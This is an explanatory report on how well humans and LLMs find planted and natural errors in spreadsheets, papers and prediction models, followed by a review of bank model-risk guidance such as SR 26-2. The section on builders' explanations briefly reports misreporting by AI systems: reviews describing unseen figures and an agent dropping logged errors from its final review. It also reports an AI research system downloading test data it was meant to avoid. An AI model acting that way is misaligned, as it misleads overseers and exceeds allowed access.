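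False alarms are harder to count than correct reports. Suppose researchers plant 10 errors and a reviewer makes 20 reports, 8 of which each match a different planted error. Recall is 80%, but the other 12 reports could be false alarms or errors that were already there, so someone has to check each one. Counting false alarms matters because a reviewer who flagged every cell in a spreadsheet would have perfect recall.

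Methods that find more errors often raise more false alarms. *Dude* (2026) compares ways of using LLMs to find mismatches between 20 research papers and their code. A single LLM found 53% of the 55 known mismatches, and 91% of its reports were right. A multi-agent method found 84%, but only 69% of its reports were right.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, describe a technique from 1972 that uses planted errors to estimate how many natural ones remain. If a reviewer finds 15 of 20 planted errors, or 75%, and also finds 30 natural errors, there were probably about 40 natural errors in total, so 10 remain. This assumes that natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If the 30 found were only half of the natural errors, there were 60 in total, and 30 remain.

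Planted errors are often easier to find than accidental ones because people tend to plant errors that are simple to define. Aurigemma and Panko avoided this problem by using 44 spreadsheets in which business students had made 97 errors of their own. Most were planning errors, in which the student had the wrong calculation in mind. The rest were mainly execution errors, such as entering the intended formula incorrectly. Other students, each inspecting one spreadsheet, found 48% of the planning errors and 69% of the execution errors.

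Overall, these inspectors found 56% of the errors, about the same as in studies with planted errors. Error-checking software did far worse on natural errors than on planted ones. In an earlier study, four tools caught between 27% and 84% of planted errors, but the two tools in Aurigemma and Panko's study usefully flagged a natural error in only 5 of 970 attempts. The studies used different tools, and the later one ignored its tools' mapping functions. Still, Aurigemma and Panko suggest that the earlier researchers mostly planted the kinds of error such software is designed to catch.

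LLM reviewers may also do better on artificial errors. In *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) tested 22 LLMs on finding mismatches between papers and code. The best found 46.7% of the real mismatches, while GPT-5 found 70.0% of the synthetic ones. GPT-5 had generated the synthetic mismatches, which probably helped it. But LLMs that did well on one set tended to do well on the other (a correlation of 0.94), so planted errors can be useful for comparing reviewers even if each reviewer would find a smaller share of real errors.

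Planted errors can also be unusually hard to find. Litvak (2026) planted errors in psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* LLMs found the first set too easily, so Litvak made later versions harder by deleting information, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure. A planted error may even be impossible to find if the edit removes every trace of the correct value.

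### What human inspectors find

In many of the relevant experiments before LLMs, people inspected spreadsheets for errors. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that people found 60% of errors on average across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total.

Detection rates vary widely between errors. In one of the studies Panko cites, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors of varying complexity. Fewer than 10% found each of the three hardest errors, fewer than 60% found even the simplest, and nobody found all 14. Omissions are especially hard to find, because no cell contains a visible mistake. Experience may not help much. Another study found that experienced users inspected spreadsheets faster but didn't find more errors.

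Adding reviewers helps, but less than it would if they missed errors independently. According to *Thinking is Bad* (2008), individual software inspectors find 40% to 60% of errors and groups find 70% to 80%. If three people each found a random half of the errors, together they would find 87.5%. One likely reason groups find fewer is that the errors one person misses are often hard for everyone.

### Auditing a model through its predictions alone

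In a November 2026 study, Liu and Yang planted errors in medical prediction models and tested whether an LLM could find them without seeing inside the models. They used records from the International Stroke Trial to train four kinds of model for each of two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. The models used 25 facts about each patient, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness. They then made three flawed copies of each of the eight clean models, bringing the total to 32.

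Each flaw changed the model's log-odds, a way of expressing a probability p as ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). Subtracting 1 from the log-odds turns a 50% risk into a 27% risk. The three kinds of flaw were:

- **An under-predicted subgroup.** The model subtracted 1 from the log-odds of patients with a particular combination of features, such as women who had lost half of their visual field.
- **A reversed risk factor.** If a factor such as drowsiness had raised the log-odds by 0.4, it now lowered them by 0.4.
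- **An implausible step.** The log-odds suddenly rose or fell by 1 at an arbitrary point, such as a blood pressure of 159.

GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times in separate sessions. It could write code to get the model's predictions for invented patients, but it had no access to the model's weights or the trial data. The prompt asked for these three kinds of problem but didn't mention planted flaws. The researchers fixed the judging rules before the first audit and later checked that GPT-6 Astra hadn't tried to look inside the models during these audits.

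GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits of flawed models (96%). All three audits of each model gave the same result, so the sample is effectively 24 models, and Astra found the flaw in 23 of them (95% confidence interval 80% to 99%). The flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversals. In 68 of the 69 successful audits, it listed the planted flaw first.

Liu and Yang wrote a script that found all 24 flaws without using an LLM. They knew the three kinds of flaw when they wrote it and gave it a list of established risk factors, whereas GPT-6 Astra had to supply the risk factors from its own knowledge. This suggests that a reviewer who knows what to look for may not need an LLM. Because the prompt named the three kinds, the study doesn't show how well GPT-6 Astra would find other kinds of flaw. For instance, a model that relied on a shortcut whose effect was in a medically plausible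 direction might not show any of the three.

GPT-6 Astra also wrote a surrogate for each model, a formula that approximates the model's predictions. On patients from later in the trial, its surrogates matched the models' log-odds with an average R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for an analyst's surrogates. But its surrogates had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's, which made them too long for a doctor to understand at a glance.

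### Long lists of problems

The audits produced 1,132 reports of problems, and Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of them by querying the models. Their rule required a reported step or subgroup effect to change the log-odds by at least 0.25 on average, enough to turn a 50% risk into about 56%. A report of a reversed risk factor passed if the factor lowered the predicted risk on average. They expected at most 10% of reports to fail, but 60% did. They then examined the failures more closely:

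| Reported problem | Checkable reports | Passed | Real but too small | True for some patients | Not found in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Wrong direction | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Subgroup | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

Most of the failed reports described steps in a model's predictions that were real but too small to pass. Two of the four kinds of model predict in steps by design, so there were many to report. Only 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers couldn't find in the model. The figure was 55% for reports that a risk factor worked in the wrong direction, which are the most directly about the mechanism.

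A user also couldn't have relied on the first problem listed. GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of clean models. In 11 of those audits, the researchers couldn't find the first problem in the model, though it may have been real for the patient profile GPT-6 Astra had constructed. Liu and Yang suggest having a program check each report against the model before a person reads it.

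GPT-6 Astra also listed 601 relationships in the clean models that went beyond established medical knowledge. Only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. An ordinary statistical search of the earlier patients' data did better, at 28%, but it listed only its 101 strongest candidates. When the researchers kept only relationships that also held in the earlier patients, the rates were similar, at 33% for GPT-6 Astra and 30% for the search.

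Few of these relationships held, probably because an accurate description of a model includes any noise the model has learned. Those that did hold are still only associations, which a confounder could explain.

### Reviewing health economic spreadsheets

Two studies presented in November 2026 at ISPOR Europe, a health economics conference, tested Claude on spreadsheets. In *Can a Large Language Model Quality Control a Health-Economic Model?*, Ribes, Szende and colleagues planted 72 errors in a real cancer model with 24 sheets and about 91,000 formula cells. They made 72 workbooks with one error each and one workbook with all 72. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every workbook three times, with plain prompts and no special tools.

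| | Found in at least two of three reviews | Found in at least one review |
|---|---|---|
| One error per workbook | 58 of 72 (81%) | 64 of 72 (89%) |
| All 72 errors in one workbook | 33 of 72 (46%) | 51 of 72 (71%) |

Claude found nearly all the hard-coded values and errors in calculation logic. It did worst on units and on numbers copied incorrectly from a source. In the workbooks with one error each, all 14 errors that it missed in at least two reviews were valid formulas that returned believable numbers. For example, if a drug costs 1,020 a month and the workbook uses 1,200, the workbook may still look correct. Ribes and colleagues expect that giving the LLM the source documents would help.

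Recall fell sharply when all the errors were in one workbook. This may be partly because a reviewer often spots an error by comparing a cell with its neighbours, which doesn't work if the neighbours are wrong too. Combining the three reviews helped much more in this workbook, adding 18 errors to those found instead of 6, because each review missed different ones. For an error-filled workbook, it therefore makes sense to combine several reviews, fix what they find and then review it again. There were seven false alarms in this part of the study.

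These results look better than the human average of 60%, but the spreadsheets and errors were different, so they don't show that Claude is the better reviewer. Older LLMs often did poorly at this kind of work. ICAEW's *The best and worst GenAIs for spreadsheets* (2025) describes tests by Simon Thorne in which even the best-performing LLMs found only some of the errors planted in a basic profit and loss statement.

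In the other ISPOR study, *Automated Quality Control of Health Economic Excel Models*, Verhoek, Serip and Zhang had a Claude agent work through two published checklists on four of the industry's own models. The agent found every major and moderate problem that human reviewers had found, and agreed with them on 95% of minor ones. It also found some problems they had missed. Each review took 28 to 116 minutes and cost $1 to $15. But the researchers planted no errors, so the results don't show how many errors both the agent and the human reviewers missed. If people find only about 60% of errors, an agent could find every error they find and still miss about 40%.

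### The TECH-VER and CDA-AMC checklists

Verhoek and colleagues used the TECH-VER checklist, from researchers in Rotterdam, and a checklist from Canada's drug agency, CDA-AMC. *TECH-VER* (Büyükkaramikli, Rutten-van Mölken and colleagues, 2019) divides a review into five stages, covering the inputs, patients' movement between health states, the results, the uncertainty analysis, and the model as a whole.

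In each of the first four stages, the reviewer locates the relevant calculations and checks that nothing is hidden or hard-coded. The reviewer then runs black-box tests, changing inputs and looking at the results without reading the formulas. If a result is unexpected, the reviewer reads the formulas to find the cause (white-box testing). The reviewer also does this for a few crucial calculations even when the results are as expected, and rebuilds a calculation only as a last resort. Running the quickest tests first saves time.

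These are some of the black-box tests:

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Weight every year of life as perfect health | QALYs equal years of life |
| Set the death rate to zero | Nobody dies |
| Add up the patients in every state of health | The total equals the number who started |
| Swap the two treatments' inputs for effectiveness, safety and quality of life | Their health results swap |
| Increase patients' body weight | A drug dosed by weight costs more |

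Büyükkaramikli and colleagues describe a student model that failed the last kind of test. The drug's cost didn't change with patients' weight because the students had assumed a constant cost. In another case, a company's submission to England's health technology agency contained a negative number of patients moving between states, which a check for negative probabilities could have caught. To improve the checklist, the researchers read each test model's formulas after running the black-box tests, and added or revised tests when they found an error the existing ones had missed.

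TECH-VER mainly checks that a spreadsheet correctly implements its design. Its developers point out that there is little use in verifying a model whose design is wrong, such as one that predicts life expectancy by rolling a die. The Canadian tool gives more attention to the design. The first 25 of the 53 items in Coyle, Haines and Lee's *Model Validation Tool to Assist in the Conduct of Economic Evaluations* (2024) concern the conceptual model, such as whether clinical experts have validated the structure and whether evidence supports assuming that a treatment's effect never fades. Another 18 items are black-box tests, many similar to TECH-VER's.

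Coyle and colleagues warn that black-box tests can't establish that a model's results are correct, and recommend reading the formulas for every important input even if nothing has looked wrong. Even after reading them, only evidence from patients can show whether an assumption, such as a drug working for life, is true.

### AI reviewers of research papers

The largest recent tests of AI reviewers use research papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers and tested 12 systems on both the altered papers and clean copies. The systems found from about 1% to 81% of the planted errors. The table shows the percentage that six of the systems found in the astrophysics papers. Claude Code is an agent that can run programs, and it used Claude Opus 4.7 in this test. Skepthical is a multi-agent reviewer that the researchers built.

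| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 4.4 | 13.3 | 2.4 | 26.7 | 11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 9.3 | 55.8 | 32.5 | 48.8 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 22.2 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 66.7 | 60.5 |
| Claude Code, one-sentence prompt | 8.9 | 42.2 | 19.0 | 44.4 | 28.8 |
| Claude Code, detailed prompt | 26.7 | 91.1 | 71.4 | 55.6 | 61.0 |
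| Skepthical | 46.7 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 82.2 | 70.6 |

Detailed instructions more than doubled Claude Code's recall. With the one-sentence prompt, it read each paper and replied without running any code, although it could have. With the detailed prompt, it wrote 21 multi-line scripts to check calculations, but it still never downloaded a cited paper. Skepthical, which has to retrieve cited papers, found far more of the citation errors. Citation errors resemble the copied numbers that Claude missed in the cancer model, because a reviewer often needs the source to see either kind of error.

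On the clean copies, fewer than 10% of reports from most systems were clearly false. Reports of mathematical errors were false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues used LLMs to make many of these judgements, and a person checked the detection results for only one paper.

An AI reviewer's recall also depends heavily on the model. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (August 2026), Alharbi reported that two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, found only 12.1% of 145 errors planted in conference papers. Each error was detectable because Alharbi left contradictory evidence elsewhere in the paper. Telling the models to cross-check the paper's claims raised the rate to 22.2%. The models also scored the unaltered papers generously, giving at least 7 out of 10 to papers that human reviewers had clearly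 rejected with an average score of 3.4.

Several AI reviewers find more errors than one, as is true of people. The best system in Litvak's study found 71 of 100 planted errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers reported all their measures, and no system flagged that some might be missing. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so pooling the systems' reports may also have added many.

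When reviewers check mechanisms, the kinds of errors they find matter more than the total number. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 papers, each with one planted error in its reasoning. The best reviewer found 27% of the errors and often missed certain kinds, including mistakes about the direction of cause and effect. It used a small LLM, so current leading models may do better.

### People working with audit agents

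Giving human reviewers an AI assistant and better records may help more than replacing them. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built an AI research system that saves every step of its work, and audit agents that answer questions about those records. They took a paper about one of the system's projects and inserted errors that misrepresented the results. Eight people then had up to an hour each to review it. Four had only the paper and the code, while the other four also had the full records and an audit agent.

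| Average per person | Paper and code | With records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Different planted errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The difference is large, but with four people in each group, one or two especially good reviewers could account for much of it. The trial also can't separate the benefit of the agent from that of the records. Of the 33 problems the assisted group reported, only 14 matched a planted error. Some of the others may have been real problems in the original paper.

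In a related experiment, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from the system's reports and altered 25 to make the results look better. With the full records, an AI auditor identified the altered claims almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.965. With only the report, its score fell to 0.268, so it must have missed most of the altered claims. Flagging every claim would have scored 0.67.

Auditors can also miss an error when the evidence for it is scattered across the records. The researchers removed a warning from another agent's report, which had said that the agent used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the change, although the evidence was in the records of several experiments.

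These experiments test only whether a report matches the work behind it, not whether that work was sound.

### What the builder's own explanation is worth

An AI system that builds a model can also explain what the model calculates, how the system chose the structure and what it checked, but this explanation may not match what the system did. Descriptions and code can differ even when people write both. Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected 92 real mismatches between papers and their code, mostly from machine-learning research. In one, the code forced certain values to lie between 0 and 1, but the paper described no such limit. LLM reviewers had the most trouble finding important steps in the code that the paper left out, so it makes sense for a reviewer to list the steps in the code first and then look for each one in the explanation.

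LLMs can also misreport what they have seen or found. In Alharbi's study, half of the reviews by models given only a paper's text described figures the models had not seen. In *ProReviewer*, the AI reviewer noted some errors in its working log but left them out of its final review. Queen and colleagues used an audit agent to investigate one of their own system's projects, and the agent found from the records that the system had downloaded test data it was supposed to avoid. A reviewer should therefore ask for the logs and code as well as the explanation.

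An LLM's stated confidence is only weak evidence that it is right. GPT-6 Astra estimated the probability that each unexpected relationship in the stroke models would hold in later patients. In pairs where one relationship held and the other didn't, it had given the one that held a higher probability about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Explanations are more useful when a reviewer can test them. GPT-6 Astra's surrogates are testable explanations because anyone with access to the model can compare their predictions with the model's. The same approach works for explanations in words, such as a statement that a workbook calculates interest from debt.

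Passing such a test shows only that the model works as described. An agent could explain either sales equation just as persuasively, by describing how advertisements attract customers or how demand follows the season. Neither explanation would be evidence about the company's customers unless it drew on something outside the sales records.

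## What bank model risk guidance asks of validators

Large banks employ validators to review models that other staff built. A developer may have spent months on a model and be under pressure to get it approved. Developers can also fail to notice what their model leaves out. Someone who never considered unemployment as a cause of loan defaults won't notice that it is missing.

The main US text on bank model validation is SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April 2026 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It replaced SR 11-7, the standard reference since 2011.

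The agencies describe three components of validation: conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. They also call for effective challenge, meaning critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed.

### A loan model that passes its back-test

Suppose defaults on a bank's fixed-rate loans depend only on unemployment: default rate = 0.5 × unemployment − 1, with every figure in percent. An LLM writes a model that uses the market interest rate instead: default rate = 0.5 × interest rate. For four years, unemployment and interest rates rise together.

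| | Unemployment | Interest rate | Actual default rate | Model | Model plus 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 4 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | |
| Year 2 | 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | |
| Year 3 | 6 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | |
| Year 4 | 7 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | |
| Year 5 | 8 | 5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Possible recession | 9 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what happened. The agencies name back-testing as one form of it, and after four years this model would have a perfect back-test. Outcomes analysis alone can't expose a wrong mechanism as long as the wrong input keeps moving with the right one. Holding out year 4 for testing would not have helped either.

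The agencies also suggest using outcomes analysis to evaluate expert judgement when a model relies heavily on it. This works for judgements about how high defaults will be, but it can miss mistakes about what causes them. A manager who insisted that interest rates cause defaults would have appeared to be right for four years.

Ongoing monitoring repeats the comparison as markets, products and customers change. It would reveal a problem in year 5, when unemployment rises and interest rates don't, but by then the bank would already have made the loans. On $10 billion of loans, the model would underpredict defaults by $50 million.

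The bank's response to the gap matters as much as noticing it. SR 26-2 lists overlays, adjustment and redevelopment as possible responses. An overlay is a correction that staff apply to a model's output. Adding 0.5 here would make year 5 exactly right, but in the recession the corrected model would predict $100 million of defaults when the true figure was $350 million. Used this way, an overlay removes the discrepancy without explaining it.

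Monitoring the inputs can give an earlier warning. If staff track unemployment alongside interest rates, they will see the two diverge before the defaults arrive. But they would only think to track unemployment if someone already suspected it mattered.

### Conceptual soundness

Evaluating conceptual soundness is the part of validation most likely to expose a wrong mechanism before it causes losses, because the validator examines the reasons for expecting the model to work. The validator reviews the model's design, assumptions, choice of data and construction, along with the tests its developers ran. In the loan example, a validator would ask why a higher market rate should cause defaults among borrowers whose payments are fixed.

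The agencies leave open how deep this examination should go. SR 26-2 states that evaluating "theoretical construction may be important for some models", while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be "more practical" for others. This flexibility is sensible because a neural network with millions of weights may have no written theory to evaluate. But interpretability measures and benchmarking don't test the same things as an evaluation of the theory.

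An interpretability measure, such as the attribution scores in the section on trained predictors, would correctly show that everything in the loan model depends on the interest rate. The validator would still need to judge whether actual defaults also depend on it.

Benchmarking compares the model with another one. If the second model also learned from interest rates over the same four years, the two would agree and both be wrong. A benchmark based on unemployment would match the first model in all four years, but in the recession scenario it would predict 3.5% where the first model predicts 0.5%. Benchmarking is therefore much more informative on conditions that haven't occurred yet. Even then, a disagreement shows only that at least one model is wrong, and the validator needs other evidence to find out which.

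### Effective challenge

The tests are useful only with effective challenge, which the Federal Reserve and the other agencies want at every stage, from development to monitoring.

Expertise helps a validator think of rival explanations and find data that separate them. In any year the interest rate is the same nationwide, but unemployment differs between regions. Suppose that in year 3 one region had 4% unemployment and another had 8%. Their default rates would be 1% and 3%, while the model would predict 2% for both. If the two regions were the same size, the model's national average would still be exactly right. The bank already had the regional records, but someone had to suspect unemployment before checking them. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the regions may differ in other ways.

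Validators need standing because the developer can easily answer their objection by pointing out that the model has been right four years running. Charles River Associates (2026), a consultancy, advises banks to judge a validation team by its expertise, objectivity and stature, and by whether it can force timely fixes. The detection rates in the previous section suggest that even a strong team will miss some problems.

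A bank might also use a second LLM to validate what the first one built. The second LLM has no bonus or deadline at stake, but it may have the same tendencies as the first. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents, for example, started from a straight-line trend. SR 26-2 asks banks to consider risk across models that rely on common assumptions, data or methods. The same reasoning would apply to models written by the same LLM, though SR 26-2 doesn't mention them. If one LLM wrote a bank's mortgage, credit card and business loan models, all three could fail in the same recession.

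The agencies come closest to distinguishing prediction from intervention when they discuss how banks use models. They warn that even a sound model can be risky if misused, and they recommend further analysis before extending a model to a new purpose. For example, a bank might use a model validated for predicting defaults to decide which borrowers to offer easier terms. As with the court risk scores in the first section, accurate predictions wouldn't show which borrowers the offer would help.

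Validators have less information when a bank buys a model, because the supplier may keep the code, data or method secret. The agencies still expect the bank to learn about the model's design and conceptual soundness, and to monitor its results. Without the code, a validator may be able to do little more than change the inputs and observe the outputs.

### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The three components of validation and effective challenge come from SR 11-7. *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, describes the new guidance as less prescriptive but with the same core. Several of the changes affect how likely a validator is to find that a model has the wrong mechanism.

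| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that applies theories, techniques and assumptions to produce estimates | A "complex" method of this kind, not simple arithmetic or rule-based software without a theory behind it |
| Theory | Published research and sound industry practice should generally support the design | Evaluating the theory may be important for some models |
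| Alternative theories | Comparing them is fundamental to sound modelling | Comparing alternative assumptions and methods is one of several possible tests |
| Small and extreme changes to inputs | Recommended where appropriate | No mention |
| Frequency | Review each model at least once a year | Depends on the model's purpose, method and changes |
| Independence | Validators should generally not be the model's developers or users | The quality of the review matters more than the organization chart |

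The fourth row may matter most for detecting wrong mechanisms. SR 11-7 recommended sensitivity analysis and tests with extreme values, similar to those in the section on simulations. SR 26-2 neither explicitly recommends nor discourages these tests. A validator can still justify them as part of checking conceptual soundness, but one who is short of time can no longer cite an explicit recommendation for doing them.

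The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, cites a 2025 clarification that the old guidance never required community banks to validate their models every year.

The new guidance also has less force. It "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", and "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The one exception, in a footnote, is that regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or engage in unsafe or unsound practices. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but it may also be relevant to smaller banks with many complex models.

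### Three cases at the edge of the guidance

SR 26-2 excludes "simple arithmetic calculations, such as those found within spreadsheets". A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI models, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. The guidance covers other AI models, such as a conventional neural network that predicts defaults. It contains nothing about models that an AI system writes, so the following readings of the first two cases are interpretation.

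The loan model above is a regression that an LLM wrote but that runs without the LLM. The most natural reading of SR 26-2 is that it covers this model, just as it would if an analyst had written the same equation. The amount of money that depends on the equation would be a better basis for deciding whether to validate it than its length, though someone could object that a one-line equation isn't "complex", a word the agencies don't define.

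The guidance does not cover the LLM itself, but the LLM's work is part of how the regression was developed. The agencies note that a developer's judgement shapes a model's design, inputs and assumptions, and ask validators to evaluate the quality and extent of the evidence from development. When an LLM made those choices, that evidence should include the prompt, the logs and the equations it rejected. If the LLM tried unemployment and dropped it because the fit was no better, a validator reading these records would have found the main weakness within minutes.

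The guidance less clearly applies if an AI agent rewrites the regression every month without anyone's approval. Each version is an ordinary regression, but a bank could argue that the whole arrangement is agentic AI, which the guidance doesn't cover. A validator who accepted that argument would stop examining the equations that set the bank's loss forecasts.

**A valuation workbook built by an agent.** A workbook that adds up branch expenses is simple arithmetic. A valuation is harder to classify. One common formula values a business as

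next year's cash flow ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

With a cash flow of 10, a discount rate of 7% and growth of 2%, the value is 200. The calculation takes one subtraction and one division, but it relies on a financial theory in which cash flow grows at the same rate forever. Raising the growth rate to 3% raises the value to 250.

The guidance excludes simple arithmetic of the sort found in spreadsheets from its definition of a model, but that doesn't exempt everything in Excel. A valuation workbook applies financial theory to produce an estimate, so it arguably counts as a model if it is complex enough, though another reader could disagree. Either way, a validator needs to trace the formulas and also ask why growth should continue at the assumed rate, since correct formulas are no evidence that it will.

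**An LLM may give the estimate itself**, as when a loan officer gives it a borrower's file and it replies that the chance of default is 3%. This case needs little interpretation, because the footnote excludes generative models, however much money depends on the answer. It is also the hardest of the three to inspect, because there is no equation or workbook to read.

Banks still need controls for the excluded tools, and the same footnote advises them to use their own risk management practices to decide which ones. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, similarly argues that banks still have to face the risks of AI while regulators hold back.

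A validator can still apply the usual checks. One is outcomes analysis, which here means comparing a few hundred of the LLM's estimates with what happened to the borrowers. Another is a what-if test, in which the validator changes one fact in a file and asks the LLM again. If the estimate moves from 3% to 6% when only the borrower's first name changes, something is wrong. The validator should run each version of the file several times, because an LLM may give different answers to the same question.

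Banks have so far used generative and agentic AI mostly for productivity and customer service, according to the OCC's spring 2026 report on risks to banks. But the regulator said they may extend it to "material financial decisions", as reported in Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. The OCC listed lack of explainability and difficulties with validation among the problems.

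In April the agencies said they planned to ask for public comment "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In early May, RealClearMarkets' *Bank Regulatory Rules Perilously Bereft of AI Guidance* (2026) complained that the agencies had given no timeline. In mid-May, Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) still described the request as planned.

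### The OCC's "Super Intelligence" framework

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "Super Intelligence" (SI) for everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence, along with its promise and advancing capabilities. The term doesn't mean that the systems outperform people. The framework mainly concerns generative and agentic systems, because SR 26-2's principles already apply to the others.

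Examiners can use its 16 components when they look at how a bank uses AI for purposes such as lending, fraud detection or trading. The central principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of a failure grow. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can make payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. The principle is also useful for models that have the wrong mechanism. The loan equation is about as simple as a model can be, but a bank could lose a great deal of money by relying on it.

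According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's position is that some established model risk principles "may be instructive" for these systems. A bank may adapt how widely, how often and how independently it reviews a system, based on factors such as the consequences of an error, how fast the system changes, whether its answers vary, and whether a supplier keeps updating it. For the LLM that estimates default risk, this could mean rerunning a fixed set of borrower files after every update, since the bank may no longer be using the version the validator tested.

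The OCC takes a similar approach to testing. The range, rigour and frequency of tests may depend on how much is at stake, and high-stakes uses may also warrant more independent validation.

The framework groups independent challenge, internal audit and testing under assurance. The OCC says assurance is meant to provide evidence that a system's controls continue to work. That is a narrower aim than finding out whether the system's estimates follow the right mechanism. If a bank requires a loan officer to approve each of the LLM's estimates, for example, an auditor could confirm that an officer approved every one, even if the LLM was responding to something irrelevant in the files and the officers could not tell.

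The framework is no more binding than SR 26-2. Morrison Foerster points out that it creates no new expectations or requirements for banks, although it gives them a good idea of what examiners may ask. The OCC expects to update the framework regularly. The agency also discloses that it prepared the framework with the help of SI, and that a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

Examiners had begun asking about AI before the framework appeared. Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were questioning banks in routine examinations about AI governance, suppliers and kill switches. A kill switch lets a bank stop a system quickly, but someone must first notice that the system is wrong.

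### Britain and Canada

British and Canadian regulators set a broader scope. Supervisory statement SS1/23, from Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate the capital they must hold. Its five principles cover identifying and ranking models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and ways to limit the damage from a weak model.

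SS1/23 counts a method as a model even if its output is qualitative, and it does not exempt generative AI. It also asks banks to consider applying the relevant controls to complex rule-based methods that materially affect decisions, even if they aren't models under its definition. A large valuation workbook could therefore be reviewed before anyone settles whether it is a model.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version of its guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline covers insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods. Institutions can match the depth of their reviews to each model's risk.

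| Case | SR 26-2 | SS1/23 | E-23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression written by an LLM | Probably covered | Covered | Covered |
| Valuation workbook built by an agent | Depends on its complexity | Probably covered, or close enough to need some controls | Probably covered |
| LLM that gives the estimate itself | Not covered | Probably covered | Covered |

These classifications are interpretations, apart from the exclusion of LLM estimates from SR 26-2. Wider coverage doesn't guarantee a better review, since a validator in London or Toronto could still approve the loan model based on its back-test.

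### The argument over lighter guidance

The OCC says the new guidance clarifies principles and sets out a risk-based approach tailored to each bank's size, complexity and model risk. Supporters argue that the old text had become a checklist. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance vendor's blog, describes examiners citing banks for missing validation documents or too few tests against alternative models. It adds that the new guidance removes the grounds for such citations, at least explicitly.

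This argument has some merit even for someone who worries mainly about wrong mechanisms. A validator can complete every form without asking why interest rates should cause defaults. If lighter guidance frees that validator from annual paperwork on fifty minor models, they have more time to investigate the one that produces the bank's loss forecasts. It is not yet clear whether banks will use the time that way or employ fewer validators.

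Critics object most to how the guidance treats AI. RealClearMarkets argues that regulators excluded generative and agentic systems just as banks were building them into lending, trading and risk management. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* adds that SR 11-7 at least made named people accountable for each model, including an owner and an independent validator. If an agent writes and revises models on its own, a bank may struggle to name anyone who made the important choices.

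Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to check that AI systems operate safely. The OCC's framework partly supports this view, because it builds on existing controls instead of creating a separate category of risk.

A second dispute concerns who checks the validators. Under SR 26-2, a bank's internal auditors assess whether its model risk practices are rigorous and effective, and generally don't repeat the validators' work. Xiao (2026), in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*, reported risk managers' warnings that the US was substituting auditors for supervisors, which could compromise independence. Internal auditors work for the bank. They may also check only that a validation took place, and not whether the validator considered another explanation, which is harder to assess.

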